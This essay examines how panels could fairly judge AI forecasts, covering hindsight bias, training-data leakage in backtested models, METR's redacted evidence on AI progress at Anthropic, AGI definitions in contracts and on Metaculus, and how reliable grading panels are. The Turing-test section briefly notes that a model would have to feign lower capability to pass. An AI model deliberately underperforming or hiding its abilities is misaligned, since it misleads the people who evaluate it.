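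The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose organisers in 2025 test forecasters on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and include it because it has resolved. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so forecasters can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one set and 10 percent in another had answers that could be inferred this way. They recommend using only questions for which organisers could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date. Anyone who tests a panel on hidden outcomes should do the same.

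Panelists may not know how a minor election turned out years ago, but anyone fit to judge in 2045 will know whether AI transformed the economy. For famous events, organisers could ask one panel to estimate the justified probability soon after the forecast and seal its answer until a later panel has written its own. If the later figure is much closer to what happened, readers should suspect hindsight bias. Mandel, in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, similarly recommends splitting the patent office's obviousness decision in two. He considers this, combined with an earlier proposal for jury trials, the only known way to eliminate the bias.

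### Models trained only on old text

A language model trained only on text from before the cut-off date has no information about later outcomes. This is the main reason to use a stored model to judge what was justified in 2026, though it is a disadvantage when judging what counts as AGI in 2046.

Researchers already try something similar when they backtest AI forecasters by asking a model to predict events whose outcomes the researchers already know. These tests show how easily later knowledge gets in. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, which answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told the model that its cut-off was November, it correctly gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a visit in October. Companies publish cut-off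 dates as guidance for users and don't guarantee that a model has seen nothing later, so the model's release date is a safer limit.

Simply telling a newer model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that models can't reliably identify when they acquired a piece of knowledge. It instead proposes breaking a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and building the forecast only from those that pass.

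A small leak can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as something that pulls the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

reported forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

Here w is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model remembers the answer. The forecast's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so its Brier score shrinks by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without leakage is 10 percent and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.81. If w is 0.5, the model reports 55 percent and scores about 0.20, so half the maximum leakage produces three quarters of the possible improvement. Leakage distorts the score most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well, which fairly describes most famous advances in AI.

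Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so no answer could have been in the training text. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, because models know more about the period just before their training ended. More data from the same test cannot separate this legitimate knowledge from a leak.

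The comparison needs additional evidence. Researchers can look for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cut-off, since accuracy should fade gradually if there is no leak, or compare the model with a similar one that couldn't have seen the answers. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of a leak among frontier models. They found no significant leak, at the dates they tested, in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore be useful, but only with a trustworthy comparison.

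Retraining a clean model on old text doesn't solve the researchers' problem, because it would be too outdated to represent the model they want to test. That isn't a problem for a panel, which wants an outdated model. But organisers would have to keep material from after the cut-off date out of every stage of training, including the examples that teach the model to answer questions. The model may also repeat forecasts published before that date, in which case its agreement with them is not independent support.

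### Evidence that stays inside a company

Even a complete archive of public documents would miss much of the best evidence about AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

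METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

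Suppose a panel in 2045 has to judge a forecast from October 2026 that AI progress would not speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. He thinks the results from internal models rule this out. He notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. If specialist evaluators could hold that view before they saw Anthropic's data, it was probably defensible on public evidence, though someone inside the company should have known better.

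The panel should therefore give separate figures for public and inside evidence, and forecasters should declare what access they had. The exact cut-off date matters because METR's conclusion became public on 5 November 2026. A forecaster on 6 November had to take it into account, though she couldn't examine most of the evidence behind it.

The official reviewers of the Iraq intelligence could read secret files, but a private panel can't force a company to share its records. Anthropic's reason for secrecy should weaken with time, since few developers in 2045 will gain much from 2026 training data. Organisers could ask companies to leave complete reports with a custodian, to be released after perhaps 15 years. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report now.

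Panels would still disagree even if they had access to all the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August report to look back at the company's models from July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

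### The 2022 Olympiad forecasts

Two forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, illustrate what a panel would have to decide. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 16 percent. The two AI safety researchers had first stated their views in November 2021. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores, though different people graded them, and Christiano later confirmed that the event they had forecast had happened.

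Yudkowsky has the better Brier score, 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano agreed with that calculation in advance, but thought it would be reasonable to update much less because neither had considered the question very carefully.

The end of February 2022 is probably the fairest cut-off date, because Christiano restated the forecasts that month and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. A cut-off in November would exclude two important results: a theorem-proving program from OpenAI that had solved two Olympiad problems, and DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote programs for coding contests. With the later date, the file would hold:

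- the exact forecasts and the rules of the challenge they referred to
- past Olympiad problems and the scores needed for gold
- OpenAI's and DeepMind's results, with any criticism published by then
- both men's written reasons
- other people's estimates, if they were dated before the cut-off.

It would exclude:

- a review from June 2022 that found unexpectedly fast progress on a set of mathematics problems
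- a system from 2024 that solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, more than the average gold medallist
- DeepMind's silver-medal result of July 2024
- OpenAI's later reasoning models and the gold-medal results themselves.

Clarifications of the question need a separate rule. On the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. His reply came long after February 2022, but it concerns what the forecast meant, so panelists should see it, though not the rest of the discussion, where traders put the chance of a gold above 80 percent.

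Neither forecaster would do especially well on diligence. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, but described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky spent less time on his. A diligent forecaster would have asked people who knew the contest. One such person, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar competition, replied to Christiano's post. The juror thought that software could already solve most of the geometry once someone had translated the problems into algebra, and that the easiest combinatorics problems would more likely than not be solvable by 2024. In a year like 2015, a specialised program might score 35 of the 42 points while still being far from able to solve the hardest problem.

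A panel could turn this into a range by multiplying three probabilities: that someone would make a serious attempt, that the system would master the easier problems, and that at least one year's problems would suit a machine. Cautious values of 50, 40 and 40 percent give 8 percent, and more generous values of 80, 70 and 60 percent give about 34 percent. The panel would have to defend each value with evidence from the file, but this range seems reasonable. Another commenter's estimate of 30 percent falls inside it. The Manifold market was still above it at 40 percent, after one trader had bet it down from 58 percent, but the market was new and used play money.

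Both forecasts fall within the range, so the panel couldn't say that Yudkowsky's was better justified. If the charter required a single number, a small hindsight bias could decide the ranking, since any figure above 12 percent is closer to Yudkowsky's. Suppose a panelist would have said 8 percent in 2022, but knowing the result moves her estimate 5 percent of the way to 100 percent. She would report 12.6 percent and rank Yudkowsky's forecast first.

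## Writing criteria and instructions for ambiguous AI milestones

An Olympiad gold medal is about as clear as an AI milestone gets, but traders still argued over whether a model could earn one on the previous year's problems. One view is that the question should have been written better, because a writer who defines every term and thinks through the awkward cases leaves the judges very little to decide. The opposing view is that benchmarks disappear and words change meaning, so after twenty years judges will have to apply the question's purpose, however carefully it was written.

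### Letter and purpose

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* state the first view well. They say that criteria should leave "little room for discretion" and that writers shouldn't worry about being pedantic. Each question should also pass a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitely whether the criteria had been met? The question of whether an AI will show a goal that its creators didn't supply has trouble passing, because someone could see everything every AI system will ever do and still not know which goals counted. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

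Metaculus resolves questions according to their written text whenever it can, for fairness. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

Following a question's literal wording can still produce an answer its writers didn't intend. An early forecasting tournament asked about violent confrontations between China and its neighbours in the South China Sea, and counted any fatal clash between countries. The question's writers had military aggression in mind, but the question was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

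In *Systematizing Epistemics*, the policy researcher David Manheim argues that a question's purpose should carry more weight in judging, and he draws an analogy with accounting. American accounting standards rely on detailed rules, which clever accountants keep finding ways around. International standards rely more on general principles, which are harder to evade but leave more cases unclear. Manheim thinks rules are most useful when people don't trust the judge or need to predict the verdict. Forecasters therefore want rules, while the people who read forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) voices the readers' complaint in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that forecasting sites are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

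Manheim uses the question of whether Congress will pass H.R. 2280, a bill against buying guns on someone else's behalf. Suppose the bill has a 10 percent chance of passing by itself, and the same measure has a 15 percent chance of passing inside another bill. Forecasters will answer the narrow question with 10 percent, but a reader who cares about gun policy wants to know the chance that the measure passes either way, which is 25 percent. If the question instead covers "a bill such as H.R. 2280", and forecasters expect judges to count two thirds of the cases where the measure passes inside another bill, they will say 20 percent. That forecast is more useful to the reader, even though it is partly a guess about the judges.

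Under Manheim's rule, judges should use a question's intent to interpret ambiguous wording, but not to override clear wording. A commenter objected that people disagree about what is clear, citing a question that seemed unambiguous to the commenter and the question's author but not to another forecaster.

A panel can mostly close this gap in the rule by having each panelist independently write down what the text implies for the case. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the text is clear enough to follow. If they split, the text is ambiguous and they should turn to the purpose.

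How much a charter should rely on a question's purpose, rather than on tight rules, depends mainly on how long the question has to last. Suppose a named benchmark or dataset has a 5 percent chance each year of closing or changing beyond use. It then has an 86 percent chance of lasting three years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty. If a question depends on four such sources, and they fail independently, the chance that all four last is about half over three years and less than 2 percent over twenty. Tight rules make sense for a question about next year, but in a question about 2046 they will probably break, and someone will have to decide what to do then.

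Metaculus makes some allowance for this. If a source becomes defunct, its administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it. They would also use common sense and take a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city to mean the next one, not those of 1945. But the platform asks its Resolution Councils for the answer that best fits both the question and its criteria, and doesn't say which should prevail if they conflict. A council judging an AI milestone will probably face that conflict.

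### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The AGI milestone in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI went through three versions in seven years. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and defines AGI in almost the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

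The contract changed the charter's "systems" to "a highly autonomous system", a small change that might have mattered in a dispute. A hundred specialised programs that together did most jobs could arguably satisfy the charter but not the contract. The word "most" is a bigger problem, because it depends on how work is measured. If office work made up 40 percent of working hours but 60 percent of wages, AI that outperformed people at all office work and no manual work would outperform them at most economically valuable work measured by wages, but not by hours.

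A later agreement, from 2023, seemed to solve this with a profit threshold. Willison quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the threshold could be many years away.

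This threshold made some sense as a contract term, since early investors could expect their full return before Microsoft lost its rights, but it is a poor definition of AGI. A brilliant system could miss it because competitors drove prices down, and a mediocre one could reach it if it had a captive market. The threshold was also less precise than it looked, because "ability to generate" doesn't mean money already earned. Somebody would have had to judge a forecast of OpenAI's profits.

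Until October 2025 that somebody was OpenAI. It needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and would have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't converted to a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In the deal that followed, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Much depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, although payments would be spread over a longer period.
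- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on the same verdict, or in 2030 if that came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

The companies published almost nothing else about the panel. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that they didn't disclose who would serve or how they would choose the members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* added that there was no public definition of AGI and no information about the panel's criteria. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but didn't say what they were. The 2019 contract doesn't settle the current definition, which had been amended at least once since then. The public knew only one of the eight choices that a charter has to fix,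 the panel's task, and didn't know the definition the panel would apply.

The published terms also limited the panel to verifying a declaration that OpenAI had made. It could reject a premature claim but apparently couldn't act if OpenAI made no claim. OpenAI had more to gain from declaring early than late, so premature claims were probably the right error to guard against, but a forecasting panel has to be able to catch late or missing declarations too.

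In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another deal, under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied. Five months later OpenAI's president was talking about an AGI era. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI might have started a dispute over a lot of money.

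The two companies removed the problem by replacing the milestone with dates and a sum of money. People who only need to divide revenue should usually do the same, but forecasters can't, because they want to know about the milestone itself.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has a long-running question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Its author avoided the word "most" and listed four tests, all of which a single system has to pass:

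1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, once an award in an annual chatbot contest.
2. It scores at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
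4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

These were concrete and difficult when the question opened. Metaculus still listed the question as open in late October 2026, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters. The lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had already passed. Some forecasters may have stopped updating their forecasts, and others may think that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has checked.

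One example is the SAT milestone, which requires a 75th-percentile score from a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. In 2016 the 75th percentile was a score of 600, which is trivial for the kind of AI that reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It is still difficult to prove that the training data contained fewer than ten exams, because companies rarely publish that information and models trained on much of the internet have very likely seen more. The limit is presumably there to stop a system from memorising answers, so a panel could serve that purpose by accepting success on newly written questions instead. If it applied the limit literally, it might never be able to answer yes.

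The Loebner Prize is a harder case because it no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the 2018 finals, the last in the traditional format. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each of the four judges questioned a different pair of one chatbot and one person. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The last contest, in 2019, was very different and had no judges.

Metaculus's separate question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous. The weakly general AI question is still usable because it only requires a test "of the type" that would have won the prize, but somebody has to decide which features define that type. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past judges had used trick questions. That excludes a casual chat with strangers, but leaves open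 how long the test lasts and whether judges know the human participants.

"Reliably" is also undefined. If judges couldn't tell a chatbot from a person at all, each would pick it as the human half the time. It would then fool at least two of four judges in 69 percent of contests, but would pass three contests in a row only 32 percent of the time. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules have the same weakness. The 2018 winner, Steve Worswick, noted that a chatbot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human, so a company would have to make its model act less capable to pass.

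Metaculus's companion question on the first fully general AI system can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. Accepting the developers' statement would let the question resolve even if nobody runs the tests. But it also gives a company with a commercial interest in the answer a large say in it, unless "credible" is interpreted strictly.

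### One benchmark with two scores

Questions about benchmarks that are still running can also be ambiguous. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. As with GPT-6 Astra in September, a question about whether any AI would score 90 percent has two answers unless it names the setup.

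The purpose of the question can decide between them. The standard setup is right if the writer wanted to compare models under equal conditions, but the better score seems fairer if the writer wanted to know what AI can do when used well, provided the adaptation doesn't supply knowledge of the puzzles. The September adapter saved the model's reasoning between requests, which is closer to letting it keep notes than to giving it the answers. A careful writer would also name the version of the benchmark, any cost limit, and who has to verify the score. But ARC-AGI-3 only launched in March 2026, and a writer that month may not have known how much such adapters would matter.

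### Whether the event or its disclosure has to meet the deadline

The company Strategy, which holds a large reserve of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May 2026 and reported the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, and traders disagreed about whether a May sale counted if nobody could confirm it until June.

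On 1 June Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Holders of 98.6 percent of the voting tokens then chose no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader argued that the voters had little choice because the note had in effect put the answer into the rules. The investment firm Galaxy's research team objected that traders who had predicted correctly would lose anyway. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that markets on the same question with later deadlines had already resolved yes without a dispute.

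Either rule would have been defensible if Polymarket had published it before anyone traded. Ignoring late confirmation lets a market pay out promptly. But on questions about when something will happen, Metaculus by default uses the date the criteria were met, even if the evidence arrives later. A trader who moved between the two platforms could easily have assumed the wrong rule.

An AI model could exist for months or years before the public learns of it, because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Suppose a laboratory finishes a qualifying model in November 2029 and announces it the following February. A question about whether such a model will exist before 2030 should resolve yes if it concerns the technology, and no if it concerns what the public knew. If companies typically hold models back for six months, a three-year question that requires disclosure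 covers only models finished in its first two and a half years. Forecasters would also have to predict when companies will announce their models.

A panel that meets well after the deadline can count evidence that emerged after the deadline, and usually should. The risk is that a company will announce in 2032 that its unreleased 2029 model was the first to qualify, and nobody outside the company will be able to check. The charter can reduce that risk by requiring records whose dates outsiders can verify.

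### Asking forecasters about the event or the panel

A writer who names a panel must also specify whether forecasters are predicting the event or the panel's vote. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two when it first reported LEAP's forecast that 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

The share of panelists an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she thinks that 85 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario if progress really is rapid, and that 20 percent will choose it if it isn't. If she believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, she should predict a share of 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 35 percent. If she instead predicts a share of 23 percent, that implies she believes the chance of rapid progress is only about 5 percent.

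Rewording the report couldn't correct the experts' answers. The question was more than three pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what to estimate. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later said he had misread it. The Institute had a good reason to ask about the vote, because it can score those predictions in 2030. But it could also have asked for each expert's own probability and put the exact question directly above the answer space.

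### A vague question rewritten

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They say they will "define what that means" then, according to The Decoder. Suppose organisers want to ask in 2026 whether AI will be able to do AI research on its own by the end of 2035. A panel of five could work from the following text, whose thresholds are only examples.

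1. Question: Did an AI system that could carry out machine-learning research without human help exist before 1 January 2036?
2. Purpose: The organisers want to know whether AI could replace a competent human researcher, from planning the experiments to a result that other researchers would rely on. It doesn't matter whether anyone sold the system or called it AGI.
3. Test: Independent researchers write 100 project briefs, and staff draw 20 at random. The system and an experienced researcher each get a month for every brief, and the system may cost up to five times as much as the researcher. Judges who don't know who produced which report choose the better one. The system passes if they choose its report at least eight times, and at least eight times again on 20 new briefs.
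4. Substitutes: If nobody runs the test, panelists use other evidence to decide whether the system would have passed. If they need to replace a benchmark or dataset, they choose the one that measures most nearly the same thing, and publish their choice before looking at its results.
5. Late evidence: The system must have existed by the deadline, but its maker need not have announced it. The panel meets in January 2038 and considers all evidence it received by the end of 2037. A claim about an unreleased system counts only if its maker provides a stored copy or records that an outsider can date to before the deadline.
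6. Letter and purpose: Each panelist first writes down alone what the text implies for the case. If at least four agree, the panel follows that reading even if it dislikes the result. If not, a majority chooses the reading that best serves the purpose.
7. Burden of proof: Each panelist gives a probability that such a system existed. The answer is yes if the median is at least 70 percent and no if it is at most 30 percent. Otherwise it is "cannot be determined". Panelists should not treat the lack of a public demonstration as strong evidence for no if companies had reasons for secrecy.
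8. Changes: The organisers may correct the text until the end of 2027. After that nobody may change it.

The organisers should attach borderline examples, because panelists can reason from them when a new case comes up.

| Case | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves the system's spending but gives no advice on the research | Yes | Permission is not help with the research |
| Engineers pick the best of 50 reports that the system wrote | No | Choosing between results is part of research |
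| Thousands of agents work together within the cost limit | Yes | The purpose concerns the work, not the number of models |
| The public version refuses some projects, but its maker shows that an unrestricted version completes them | Yes | The question is about ability |
| The system succeeds only with software that engineers wrote for the test briefs | No | The engineers did part of the work |

A system exactly as good as the researchers would win only half of the 20 comparisons on average, so the threshold of eight is not as low as it may look. Such a system would pass one round 87 percent of the time and both rounds 75 percent of the time. A system that wins a quarter of comparisons on average would pass one round 10 percent of the time but both only 1 percent of the time, so the second round is worth having if many companies are likely to try.

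Forty briefs would take more than three years of researchers' time, so it may well be that nobody will pay for the test. The substitutes clause would then matter most. It requires panelists to make the kind of counterfactual judgment that the AI Forecasting Resolution Council hoped to provide, and they will find this easier with a described test in mind than with only the phrase "able to do research".

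Allowing "cannot be determined" as a verdict is honest, but discarding those questions can distort forecasts. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a qualifying system will exist. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that secrecy will prevent the panel from deciding. If it doesn't, the panel will fail to decide only 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who is scored only on decided questions should say 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.54), or 27 percent, even though she believes the chance is 40 percent. The panel should therefore publish its median probability whatever the verdict, so that the organisers can use it to score forecasts when the answer isn't clear.

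Metaculus warns about a related imbalance in questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but none to resolve no. Here the panel can resolve the question as no if it finds that the best systems of 2035 still depended on people, so organisers should collect evidence of failures as well as successes.

The easiest way to improve the criteria is to test them before publishing. The organisers could invent 30 cases set in 2035, including a discontinued benchmark and a company that refuses to share its logs, and ask five people who didn't draft the criteria to apply them separately. Where they disagree, the organisers can rewrite the clause or add the case to the table before anyone has a forecast to defend.

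## How reliable panels are, and how many judges are enough

Competent people will sometimes read the same file and reach different answers, even when organisers have tested their criteria on invented cases. Whether a bigger panel would help depends on why they disagree. Errors that differ from judge to judge tend to cancel out as the panel grows, but adding judges won't correct a mistake that they all make.

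### Bias and noise

Suppose the justified probability of an event is 10 percent, and five panelists answer 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 percent. Their average is 20, so their shared bias is 10 points. The scatter of their answers around that average is noise. The squared errors average 230, which is the squared bias (100) plus the variance of the answers (130). If the panel reports its average, the squared error falls to 100, all of it from bias.

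Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise into three kinds in *Noise* (2021). Level noise occurs when some judges are more severe than others in every case. Pattern noise occurs when judges see particular cases differently. For example, one panelist may be strict about robots and lenient about software, while a colleague is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might answer differently on another day, perhaps after reading an alarming news story.

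Organisers can correct for severity if each judge grades many cases. They can't do this for a panel that rules on a single AGI question, because nobody can tell whether a panelist who votes no is severe or right. Organisers can measure occasion noise by giving panelists the same file again after several months.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If two judges each say yes to half of the cases and agree on 80 percent of them, the chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is 0.6. But if each says yes to 90 percent of the cases, the chance agreement is 82 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

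Kappa can therefore look poor when most cases get the same answer. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, compares Cohen's kappa with an alternative version and disputes the common view that peer review is unreliable. Anyone who reports kappa should also give the raw agreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more useful for scores. It is the share of the variation in judges' scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than differences between the judges. If the ICC for single scores, also called the reliability of one judge, is 0.3, then 30 percent of the variation comes from the cases.

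Neither measure shows whether the judges are right. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each, and so would agree with each other but choose badly.

### Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions

The most comparable evidence for AI panels comes from people who graded old technology forecasts. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide".

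Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, of which 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". About five people from another volunteer site made 204 assessments and were harsher, with 30 percent in the true categories and 57 percent in the false ones. The second group covered all but one of the statements, so the gap probably comes more from the graders than the predictions. With so few people, one or two severe graders could have caused much of it.

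Kurzweil had graded himself too, and counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. He had an obvious interest in the result, but he also divided his text into predictions differently from Armstrong. Armstrong listed the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use separately from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A grader who treated the two as one prediction could fairly have marked it false. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 percent, while Armstrong had graded a small sample himself and found half of the predictions at least partly true.

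Some of the disagreement arose because Armstrong told the volunteers to decide for themselves what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant. That is reasonable for a survey of how readers understood the book, but a panel should agree on what such words mean before grading.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments, and about half of the grades were a plain "false". The standard deviation of the grades for each statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean that everyone agreed and 2 that half the volunteers answered "true" and half "false". The volunteers agreed perfectly on five statements, all false predictions about virtual reality.

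The volunteers disagreed most about the claim that computing was everywhere, so it was "rarely an issue" if a student had no computer. The standard deviation for that claim was 1.7, close to the maximum. The next most divisive statement was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating computer memories. A larger panel would have given a more precise measure of these disagreements but would not have resolved them, because the problem was the words "everywhere", "rarely" and "fully".

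The 2020 figures allow a rough estimate of one volunteer's reliability. The grades had an overall variance of about 2.1, and disagreement about the same statement accounts for at least 0.94 of that 2.1. One volunteer's reliability was therefore at most about 0.56, and probably nearer 0.5. This is fairly good for unpaid graders working from vague sentences, but many of the statements were plainly false and so easy to grade. Nobody would convene a panel for such statements, so a panel's reliability on the cases it gets could be considerably lower.

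Averaging the grades also affected the result. About 12 percent of the individual grades were "true", but only three of the 105 statements had an average grade that rounded to "true", compared with 32 that rounded to "false". An average rarely reaches the end of a scale, because a few dissenters pull it towards the middle.

Most of the volunteers probably shared some assumptions too, since Armstrong recruited them largely through LessWrong, a forum whose members write a lot about AI. A commenter on the first results suggested that graders might mark a correct prediction as false because they didn't know about the latest technology. Recruiting another hundred people from the same forum wouldn't correct that error.

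### Grading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb Research, a small research firm, graded predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The team searched 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and hired people to help score hundreds of predictions. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

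Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead and found that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. These rates leave out the near misses, which are the predictions that scored 1. If a writer had 40 clear successes, 20 near misses and 40 clear failures, the success rate would be 50 percent with the near misses left out and 40 percent with them counted as failures.

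The team also had to decide what counted as a prediction. It scored one passage as unambiguously right even though the passage was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Arb offered readers $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet they got it to correct, which is a cheap way to find factual mistakes but won't settle a disagreement about what a prediction is.

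In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten of them could be matched with Arb's, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. Ten cases are too few to establish much. The agreement also isn't an independent check on either set of scores, because Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

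### Two committees for the same papers

Comparing the grades of volunteers who work alone can show how much individuals differ, but not whether two committees would reach the same verdict. The best experiments on that question come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its organisers had two independent committees review the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26 percent). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other rejected about half of those.

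In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers from 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent, so kappa was about 0.34. A different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

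On 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts. Evidently, a panel can be unanimous because it happened to get like-minded members.

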